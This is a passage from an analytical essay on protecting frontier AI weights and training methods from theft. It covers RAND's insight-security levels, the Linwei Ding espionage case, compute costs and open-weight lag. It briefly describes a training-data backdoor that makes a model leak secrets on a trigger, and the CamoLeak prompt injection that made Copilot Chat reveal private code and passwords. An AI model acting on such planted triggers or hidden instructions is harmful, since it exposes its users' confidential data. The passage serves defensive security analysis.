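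But these scores measure performance and give little evidence of where an improvement came from. Sutskever believed, based on online posts in late 2025, that companies were by then using more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If he was right, a good share of recent progress came from something other than larger pretraining runs, and part of the first premise has already come true. This hasn't weakened the case for guarding weights, though, because the new training is expensive and its results end up in the weights.

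The ARC-AGI-3 results also include tentative evidence in the other direction. Astra scored 99.9 per cent instead of 62.7 with a different scaffold, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so a thief who took only its weights would have missed whatever the scaffold added. The difference is large, but it comes from one benchmark, and scaffolds may matter less elsewhere.

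### What would count as a change of paradigm

Part of the dispute is over words. Byrnes counts models with reinforcement learning, tools and scaffolds as language models, so by his definition Astra belongs to the old paradigm however well it scores. He wants to see something that could, for example, start a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He doesn't think language models will ever do that, and if one did, it would be strong evidence against his view.

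Silver and Sutton focus on whether agents learn mainly from their own experience or from human data. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks is a step towards learning from experience, although it usually starts from a model pretrained on human text. Sutskever is looking for a principle that would let AI generalise as reliably as people do. He thinks current methods will improve for a while and then "peter out", and he estimated that a system that learns like a human would take 5 to 20 years. A year of good benchmark results is consistent with both views.

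Patel's standard is more practical: an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his channel as well as a human editor would. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn this well across office work by 2032. The *AI 2027* author who replied to him gave the same odds by the end of 2028. Patel expects companies to release a broken early version first, rather than a single dramatic breakthrough.

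Patel put the choice more sharply in December 2025. He argued, in extracts collected in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), that models will either soon learn on the job, which would make it pointless to train them in advance on web browsers and spreadsheets, or they won't, in which case AGI is not close. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less convinced by many of his reasons for expecting slow progress. Patel's choice also leaves out the possibility that a model could become dangerous through advance training alone, for example by getting very good at finding software flaws, long before anyone agreed to call it AGI. The dangerous capability would then be in its weights, and the old reasons for guarding them would apply in full.

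These disagreements leave open how quickly a new method would spread. In the interview, Patel suggested that once one company released a human-like learner, others could learn from the product how to build one. Sutskever thought they would learn only that something different was possible, though he called that useful information too. He expects rivals to scramble and produce something similar after a while, as they have before. He also declined to describe his own ideas about generalisation, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He evidently thinks some methods are worth keeping secret, at least from competitors.

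The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 are the closest thing to a test so far. OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering, came out well over a year after GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, only months after o1 first appeared, and described its training procedure in a paper. Patel notes that the procedure looks simple at a high level, although arriving at it took a great deal of engineering and many abandoned alternatives. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek had o1's weights. It did have chips, a strong base model and an experienced research team, so the episode shows how a well-equipped rival can get around weight security but is much weaker evidence about a group with none of those things.

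## Whether training methods can be kept secret

A rival can learn a laboratory's methods without obtaining its weights. Someone may copy the code or documents, an employee may take the knowledge to a new job, or the rival's own researchers may work out the method independently. Security measures can make copying harder and limit how much any one employee knows, but they can't stop other people from discovering the same method.

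A July 2026 RAND study of the problem, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, sorts methods into three groups by the stage at which a developer uses them. Pretraining methods include architectures such as the transformer, and rules for splitting a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more data. Post-training methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. The third group contains methods for running a finished model, such as having a small, fast model draft text that the large one checks.

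### Six properties of a method

Each of these groups contains both one-line tricks and large engineering systems, so a method's group is a poor guide to how easily it will leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore look at six properties. Four of them (complexity, access, medium and observability) affect how a method gets out, and the other two (transferability and shelf life) affect how valuable it is to whoever gets it.

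Two methods from opposite ends of the range illustrate the properties. One is Xiaomi's fix for its router, which left the router's weights unchanged during reinforcement learning. The other is a complete training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. Xiaomi has published its fix, but suppose a company wanted to keep both methods secret.

| Property | Router fix | Training pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
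| Complexity: how much is there to convey? | One sentence | Tens of thousands of lines |
| Access: who needs it for their work? | The few people who set up the training run | Everyone who runs, repairs or extends the pipeline |
| Medium: where does it exist? | In people's heads, chat messages and a line of settings | In code stores, manuals and laptops, and in the experience of its engineers |
| Observability: can outsiders detect it? | Hardly, unless they have copies of the weights from before and after | Only indirectly, for example from how fast new models appear |
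| Transferability: where else does it work? | In other models with routers | Partly tied to the company's own chips and software |
| Shelf life: how long does it give an advantage? | Until another team meets the same fault and tries the same thing | Longer, since rebuilding it takes time, though parts of it keep going out of date |

An engineer could reveal the router fix in casual conversation without noticing, but the pipeline is too long to recite, so a thief would have to copy it. Its size still protects it much less than a weights file's size does. At 40 characters a line, its 50,000 lines of code take up about two megabytes, and the terabyte of weights in the earlier example is roughly 500,000 times larger. A limit on outgoing data that would make copying those weights take 35 days would let the whole pipeline out in about six seconds.

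Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism is short enough for someone to give away in a phone call that a stranger overhears.

People usually reveal only the idea behind a method in conversation, but making the method work also takes code, settings and a memory of what failed. Overhearing that a laboratory freezes its router saves someone a few experiments, but a person who hears only that it "does reinforcement learning on programming tasks" still has most of the work to do.

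### How methods get out

The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by worksheet, and the team interviewed eight experts at greater length. It also searched academic, commercial and government literature, including accounts of past espionage. The experts judged whether each kind of attack was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and the team combined their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5.

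Most of the participants worked in security. Only one listed expertise in AI research, and one in AI safety. The panel was well suited to judging how a spy would get in, but it had few people who know what a rival laboratory could do with part of a method. The scores are also opinions about what attackers could do rather than counts of actual attacks.

The result is a list of 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Thirty-eight of them come from the earlier list, because someone who can break into a server to steal weights can also steal code. The other six are new:

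- drawing information out of employees in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets when it meets a trigger

Five of the six consist of listening, watching or talking. Nobody could realistically steal a trillion weights that way, but a microphone in a meeting room can pick up a research review.

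The experts rated human routes, including bribery and blackmail, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, and worried about them more than anything else. But many leaks require no such pressure. Researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they meet competitors at conferences. They may not know which details their employer considers secret, and a stranger's technical questions sound much like a colleague's. A skilled questioner can piece together a method from several people without any of them realizing they have given anything away.

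According to the experts, even amateurs can use some routes of attack, including unsecured passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, and tampering with the free software that AI laboratories rely on. Most of these routes depend on carelessness by the defender.

AI tools have added another way for secrets to leak. A coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may suggest lines from a project that its user has no permission to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration, called CamoLeak, in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from private projects.

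### An engineer at Google

Linwei Ding used one of the simplest ways to take secrets, copying his employer's files. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he left the company.

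Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes the indictment of Ding in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays on the race to build AGI. According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Aschenbrenner thinks Google probably has the best security of any AI laboratory.

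At Ding's trial, prosecutors told the jury about more than 2,000 pages of confidential material. As plain text, that would be about six megabytes, so even a strict limit on outgoing data would have made no difference. Aschenbrenner believes Google caught Ding only because Ding drew attention to himself by starting a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a document from this company, Zhisuan, mentioned Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Zhisuan was still only proposing to build such a platform.

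Much of what Ding took concerned the design of Google's chips and networking hardware, which is not a method in RAND's sense. But he also took the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count techniques for spreading training over many chips as pretraining methods.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that the judge had dismissed all the espionage counts, because the evidence didn't prove that Ding knew or intended when he did the copying that it would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September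 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, which was more than the standard range of zero to six months.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, more than four years after the first upload, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Punishment this slow may deter other engineers, but it can't take back anything Ding passed on.

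Prosecutors would have had much less evidence to show a jury if Ding had remembered the main ideas and gone to work for a competitor, instead of taking files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a former employee may not even realise that some know-how belongs to the old employer. Aschenbrenner says he heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. A company that hires an experienced researcher inevitably gets some of what that person has learned, even though recruiting is not theft. California, where many of the leading American laboratories are based, also voids nearly all agreements not to join a competitor.

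### Compartments instead of a single guarded file

A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers and ban copies on laptops, which rules out entire classes of attack. It can't confine methods this way, because researchers have to write code, discuss results and show each other slides. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their defences on compartmentalization, dividing up what a company knows so that few people or machines have all of it.

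They explain their five insight security levels with a story about an invented company whose training team has developed a recipe that greatly reduces the computing a model needs. Dr Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the mix of data. At a company with no precautions, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen saves it to her laptop. The table shows what happens at each level. The attackers are the same five classes as for weights, and each level assumes the corresponding protections for weights are already in place.

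| Level | Some of the measures it adds | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Systems that detect break-ins; most other measures carry over from weight security | She logs in and reads the full recipe, as any employee could |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary |
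| ISL3 | Compartments with codenames and separate confidentiality agreements, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices | A training researcher writes a summary without the actual techniques and sends it through a channel that logs the transfer and raises an alert |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, networks cut off from outside, shielded rooms, rules on travel and social media | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked |
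| ISL5 | Separate guarded buildings, staff with government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so her request goes through an office that never sees technical content, and the answer arrives on a physical disk |

Dr Chen needed only a fact about the recipe, not the recipe itself. Compartments work well when most people can do their jobs with facts like this, and badly when they have to combine the details of several methods. Combining methods is a particular problem at ISL5, where nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

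Compartments can limit how much of a company's methods leaks without reducing the chance of a leak. Suppose 100 people know all the methods, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and any leak reveals everything. If the company splits the same people into five compartments of 20, each knowing a different part of the methods, the chance of at least one leak is still 63 per cent. But the chance of a leak from any particular compartment is about 18 per cent, and the chance that all five leak in the same year is 0.02 per cent.

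These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person is an independent risk. A spy who gets into the company's shared computer systems could reach all five compartments at once, which is why ISL4 gives each its own encryption keys. Still, the calculation suggests that compartments protect a whole body of know-how better than a single idea. If everything depends on one sentence that 20 people need to know, an 18 per cent chance of losing it each year is still high.

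Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard ISL1 and ISL2 as ordinary good practice, which many laboratories may already follow. ISL3 noticeably restricts daily work but is comparable to what security-conscious defence contractors do. The two highest levels would probably change how a laboratory operates and considerably hinder research, and they might require years of preparation and government help.

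The experts agreed on the lower levels and on the need for compartments, but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some with a background in cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought a company needed them to defend against a foreign state. Those from the intelligence world presumably know more about what foreign states do, but they may also overestimate the risk of spying.

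### Methods first or weights first

Security staff and money are limited, so a laboratory has to decide what to protect first. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as an example. Someone who had obtained it before its inventors published it wouldn't have had a usable model, but could have made each of their own later models much easier to use. To benefit, they would have needed the chips, data and staff to train models, or a buyer who had them.

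In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that methods need the strictest protection years before weights do, because laboratories were already developing the key methods for AGI but its weights didn't exist yet. He thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4 without knowing how it was trained, but could use a new training method in every later training run.

Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. Two years' worth of secret methods would therefore be worth as much as having ten times the chips, and four years' worth as much as a hundred times. He guesses that American export controls on chips make computing about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. If so, leaking a single year's methods would cancel out the effect of the controls.

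The threefold figure is reasonable as an average. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But this estimate covers all progress, and for most of that time researchers published nearly everything. A rival can read published methods and develop others itself, so it gains only the remainder by theft. Aschenbrenner expected that remainder to grow because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. He may be right, but nobody outside the laboratories can measure how large it is.

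Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets can be protected. He estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. He points to quantitative trading firms, which make money from secret strategies. People in that business told him they could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these firms stay ahead.

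The comparison with trading firms is encouraging, but it makes AI laboratories look slightly better at keeping secrets than they are. A trading firm doesn't have to show anyone its strategy, while an AI company sells access to the model its methods produced. Trading firms can also pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for a while, but such agreements are difficult to enforce in California.

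There is also a good case for starting with weights. They are easier to guard, so the same effort achieves more, and guarding them also protects whatever they reveal about methods. Many more people could use stolen weights than stolen training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend an order, but they give the example of a company that thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights, which might reasonably aim for WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods.

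Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on when he made it. Laboratories could put off securing weights in 2024 if nobody could do much harm with a model of that time, but they can't once a model can do something dangerous. If a model becomes good enough to do AI research, whoever steals it can use it to invent new methods, so its weights would be worth more than any single technique. Aschenbrenner accepts this. He most fears the theft of an automated researcher's weights just as it begins to speed up AI development, and he wanted laboratories to start preparing at once because the necessary security would take years to build.

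The two positions are therefore closer than they look, and they differ partly over who the attacker is. A laboratory worried about a rival state with its own chips has good reason to protect its methods early, while one worried about terrorists or criminals should give priority to protecting its weights at almost any date.

### Independent discovery

All these defences guard only against leaks. DeepSeek may not have needed a leak to produce R1, which came out about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024.

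DeepSeek may have started with clues from OpenAI. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it worked through a problem before answering, and OpenAI said publicly that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to do this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as an example of something outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI kept the training details secret, but once it sold the product, every competitor could see that the approach worked.

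In February 2024, seven months before the preview of o1, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. This makes independent discovery more likely than theft, at least for that part of the method. DeepSeek may still have had some help from gossip or from former employees of American companies, which would be very hard for an outsider to detect.

Secrecy has sometimes gained more time than this. Aschenbrenner's favourite example, from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, is the physicist Enrico Fermi's work on graphite. In 1940 Fermi, then in the United States, found that graphite could probably serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In early 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite himself, made a mistake and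 concluded that it wouldn't work. The Germans had no published figure to check his result against, so they missed the error and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their project.

Bothe was trying to discover independently what Fermi had found, and his experiment came within months of Fermi's. If he had measured correctly, Fermi's silence would have gained the Allies very little. Secrecy helped because it left Bothe's mistake uncorrected. An AI company could benefit in the same way by hiding which of several promising approaches had succeeded, but only until it released a product that revealed the answer.

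A method can also stop being secret without a leak, if someone else discovers it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. GCHQ kept his work classified, and almost perfectly secret, until 1997. But its lead lasted only four years, because three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed essentially the same system in 1977 and published it.

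How long a method stays secret depends heavily on how many others are looking for it. Suppose each rival has a 5 per cent chance of finding a method in any given month. With one rival, the method has about a 54 per cent chance of staying undiscovered for a year. With ten rivals working independently, that chance drops to 0.2 per cent. Real rivals aren't independent, since they read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people, but the difference is so large that it would remain even after a substantial correction for this.

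The purpose of the secrecy determines which of these numbers matters. A government that wants to stay ahead of one particular country can hope for something like the first. For non-proliferation, the relevant number is closer to the second, because any of the ten might publish the method for everyone to use.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought that without them, China would be stuck once it ran out of data for pretraining. He correctly expected reinforcement learning to be a large part of what came next, but as far as the public record shows, DeepSeek didn't have to steal the method. DeepSeek's paper on R1 then made the basic method available to people who could never have discovered it themselves, whatever OpenAI did to protect its own version.

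## What a thief still needs: chips, data and skilled people

Few readers of DeepSeek's published account of how it trained R1 could repeat the work, because they lack the chips and a strong base model. Someone who steals a secret method is in the same position. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen insights could save an adversary years of work, but they also describe AI capability as largely a product of compute, data and algorithms. A thief who takes only the algorithms still has to get the compute and data elsewhere.

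Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for any given result to a third. A laboratory with 100,000 chips can now do work that used to take 300,000, a gain equivalent to 200,000 chips, while a group with 100 chips gains the equivalent of 200.

For non-proliferation, it matters more whether an actor can now build something it couldn't before. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 10 million chip-days to train. Here is how long a run of that size would take three different actors.

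| Chips | Without the method | With the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 days | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 2.7 years | 11 months |
| 100 | 274 years | 91 years |

The method most helps the actor in the middle, perhaps a mid-sized company or a government, which can now finish training the model within a year. The smallest group would need six or seven successive threefold improvements to train it in 100 days. This calculation works less well for data and skilled staff, because extra chips can't easily make up for a lack of either.

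### More actors catch up while the leaders move on

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because methods improved and chips became cheaper. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model.

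They illustrate both effects with a large laboratory, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. As training gets cheaper, the laboratory reaches a new capability first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the laboratory can do much more, so it usually encounters new dangers first and can use the time before the others catch up to prepare defences.

But a lead is of limited use where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. A lead also shrinks as performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that the leaders gained almost nothing from more computing while others caught up.

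A rival state that wants to lead has to worry about both effects, but a terrorist group doesn't need the best model, so it benefits from the access effect alone.

### Gains that grow with scale

The three-actor example assumed that a method helps equally at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that some of the most important methods help more at some scales than at others. They trained small language models of different designs and measured how much computing each needed to predict text equally well. They mainly compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that the transformer replaced.

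The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers estimate a 77-fold gap at the scale of 2017's models. Most of the other changes they tested, such as newer ways of keeping a network's internal numbers in range, gave less than a twofold gain each and helped about equally at every scale.

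They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, methods had become 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM. The transformer and a better rule for dividing computing between a bigger model and more data accounted for 88 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. In their smallest experiments, all the improvements together came to less than a hundredfold, even with generous allowances for better data. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained much more from new methods than small developers have.

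Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations, while the results have been extrapolated to scales up to five orders of magnitude larger. It also argues that much of the progress came from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test themselves. Their study also doesn't cover methods introduced after 2023, including the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

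An H100 performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would complete 10¹⁶ operations, the scale of the smaller experiments, in 25 seconds. It would need about 9,000 hours for 1.3 × 10²², the scale at which the transformer's advantage became enormous. At $2 an hour, that would cost $18,000, which a criminal group with $1 million could afford. The study therefore supports the claim that new methods widen the leaders' lead better than it supports the claim that they are useless to everyone else.

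The need for large-scale computing may do more to keep others from rediscovering a method than to stop someone who has stolen it. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes tests on a model with 165 million weights, in which three improvements that work at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain. He estimates that the transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 times or more, but only with enough computing. A researcher with a few chips could test such a method, see little benefit and drop it, while someone who has stolen a large laboratory's experimental results already knows that it works.

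Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that laboratories with the most computing power make most of the important innovations because they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. The modern transformer-based language model, the rules for scaling it up and the first reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention, and a shortage of chips gives a laboratory a strong reason to look for more efficient methods.

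Copying an innovation also takes time. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Epoch AI doubts that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' chips could make up the difference through copying and other ways of saving computing. That conclusion concerns competition at the frontier and doesn't address whether such a developer could reach one dangerous capability a year or two late.

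### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

The best-known evidence that outsiders can train strong models cheaply is DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training it took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar or lower quality, took about 11 times as many hours on better chips.

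The figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies ordinary formulas to the model's size and training data and arrives at about 2.5 million hours. DeepSeek used its chips efficiently, but the usual relationship between computing and results still held.

DeepSeek stated in the same report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs. If the final run took 23 per cent of DeepSeek's research computing, as at MiniMax, that computing cost about $24 million in all, or about $46 million if the share was 12 per cent, as at Z.ai. A thief with the complete recipe could avoid much of the spending beyond the final run.

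The rental price also assumes that somebody will rent out the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for about two months. At a rough guess of $30,000 each, buying them would cost about $61 million, not counting a building or networking equipment. A group that rented them instead would have to satisfy a cloud company that may want to know who its customers are. Money isn't always the obstacle. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

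The $5.6 million also excludes salaries and the work of collecting 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A thief who copies the training code without the data may be able to replace ordinary web pages fairly easily, but not material that specialists wrote to order.

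A model whose recipe is public gives a better idea of what a thief who has the method would still need. Olmo 3's developers released its data and code as well as its weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of training the 32-billion-weight version at $2.75 million, again assuming $2 per chip-hour. That is about 1.4 million chip-hours, so a group with 100 chips would need about 19 months to follow the published recipe.

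The same report gives some idea of the skill involved. To choose one setting for a single stage of post-training, the team tried four values on 256 chips each for 36 hours, which would cost about $74,000. An unstable cluster delayed another stage by several days. A written recipe can describe known faults, such as the one in Xiaomi's router, but somebody still has to recognise the new ones that different chips and data produce.

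People who can do this are expensive. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so a criminal group's entire $1 million would employ fewer than three of them for a year. AI coding agents may reduce the number of people needed, and the reproduction of AlphaFold 2 shows that plenty of talented people work outside the largest companies, but a group that has to recruit in secret can't advertise for them.

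### The cost of running a stolen model

A thief who has the weights avoids nearly all of these costs but still has to pay for inference. That expense has become more important since reasoning models appeared, because they give better answers when they use more computation on each question.

Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that greater use of inference makes weights less worth stealing. Suppose training budgets stop growing while developers improve their models by using 100 times as much inference on each task. A thief would save only the cost of training, which hasn't risen, and would have to pay the much higher running costs. Anyone who used the stolen model as widely as the leading companies use theirs would spend far more on running it than the theft had saved.

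The argument depends on how many tasks the thief wants done. If a task takes $1,000 of inference, a million tasks cost $1 billion, about twice the estimated cost of training Grok 4. But a group that needs help with 20 steps of an attack pays only $20,000. In a later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord writes that inference costs only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, and he makes an exception for thieves who want a few tasks done well, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons.

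With heavy inference, such people may not even need to steal a model. Ord cites a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining, until the gains level off. A weaker model given longer to think may then be good enough. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that malicious users could turn to open-weight models for this reason, instead of trying to get around the safeguards on a company's best model.

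High running costs may not last, either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To match that in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens and cost about a third as much, despite its higher price per token.

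Someone who stole a model in April wouldn't have got all of that reduction. Cheaper chips and better software for running models help with old weights too, but much of the saving comes from new models that reason more concisely or do the same work with fewer weights. To get the rest, the thief would have to retrain the stolen model, steal another or wait for an open-weight one. Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the true fall may be slower.

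A high bill may also just mean that the model is doing a larger task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from Redwood Research, recommends comparing the cost of inference with what a person would charge for the same work. By that measure, $1,000 is cheap for a task that would take a specialist a month, particularly if no specialist would agree to do it.

### A method that works on ordinary hardware

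The premise that many actors could use a method once they knew it is therefore true of companies and governments with thousands of chips, but mostly false of small groups. It would also be true of small groups if a method needed only hardware that almost anyone can buy or rent.

Some narrow systems already take little computing to train. Pilz and colleagues put the training of the first AlphaFold at 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One H100 could do that in about 70 hours, for $140. They warn that specialised models of how viruses interact with their hosts could help someone develop a biological weapon without much computing. Limits on chips would hardly hinder anyone training such a model, so the remaining obstacles are data and expertise.

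Nobody has publicly shown anything similar for general-purpose AI. It would be convincing if a team rented eight chips for a month, for about $11,500, and trained a model that matched a recent frontier model at something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The team would have to start from random weights and use no other model's outputs. Many impressive low-cost results start from a model that somebody else spent millions pretraining, so they show that the model is useful but not that its pretraining was unnecessary.

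A second team would then have to repeat the result from the written description and publicly available data, and include the cost of failed runs in its total. Both models should also be tested on problems their developers hadn't seen, since training a small model for a particular benchmark is much easier than making it generally capable.

Small experiments might give earlier signs. If a new design trained on one chip matched conventional models trained with a thousand times as much computing, and kept that advantage as the tasks got harder, there would be good reason to worry before anyone built a dangerous version. The leading laboratories' spending would be a poor guide, because a laboratory that found such a method could use it to get even more from a large cluster (the performance effect) and would probably keep buying chips.

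## How fast stolen weights and stolen methods lose their value

A thief's chips, data and staff determine how useful a stolen asset is at first, but how long it stays useful depends on what everyone else does. A stolen model gives an advantage only until the thief could have got an equally good one without stealing, for example by downloading one. A stolen training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, but the advantage from stealing it ends once the thief would have invented the method or read about it anyway.

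For weights, the advantage is a difference:

lead = capability of the stolen model − capability of the best model the thief could have without stealing

The first number stays the same unless the thief trains the model further, while the second keeps rising. A stolen method instead multiplies what the thief can achieve with a given amount of computing. If it triples efficiency, each training run achieves as much as a run with three times the computing would have without it. This advantage disappears once the thief could have obtained the method without stealing it.

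### A stolen model and the best free one

For a group that can't train a frontier model, the alternative to theft is usually the best open-weight model. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that since January these models had lagged the best closed ones, whose weights are not public, by an average of four months on the Capabilities Index. Figures Epoch AI compiled in September show that the frontier score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, four months of progress is 14 × 4/12, or about 5 points. Stealing the best released model therefore gives the thief a lead of about 5 points, which halves after two months and disappears after four.

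Five points is probably an underestimate, because Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11) when they measured it directly. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the discrepancy seems to come from their lenient definition of catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they instead required a higher central score, the lag grew to six months, or 7 points at the same rate.

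The lead also depends on the date of the theft, because new models arrive at irregular intervals. In Epoch AI's September figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5. The best open-weight model at the time, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151. A thief who stole Fable 5 on its release day would have led open-weight models by about 11.5 points. At 14 points a year, they would need almost ten months to close that gap. Five weeks later, however, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 157.3, which would have cut the lead to about 5 points.

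Other measurements of the lag range from about three to ten months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

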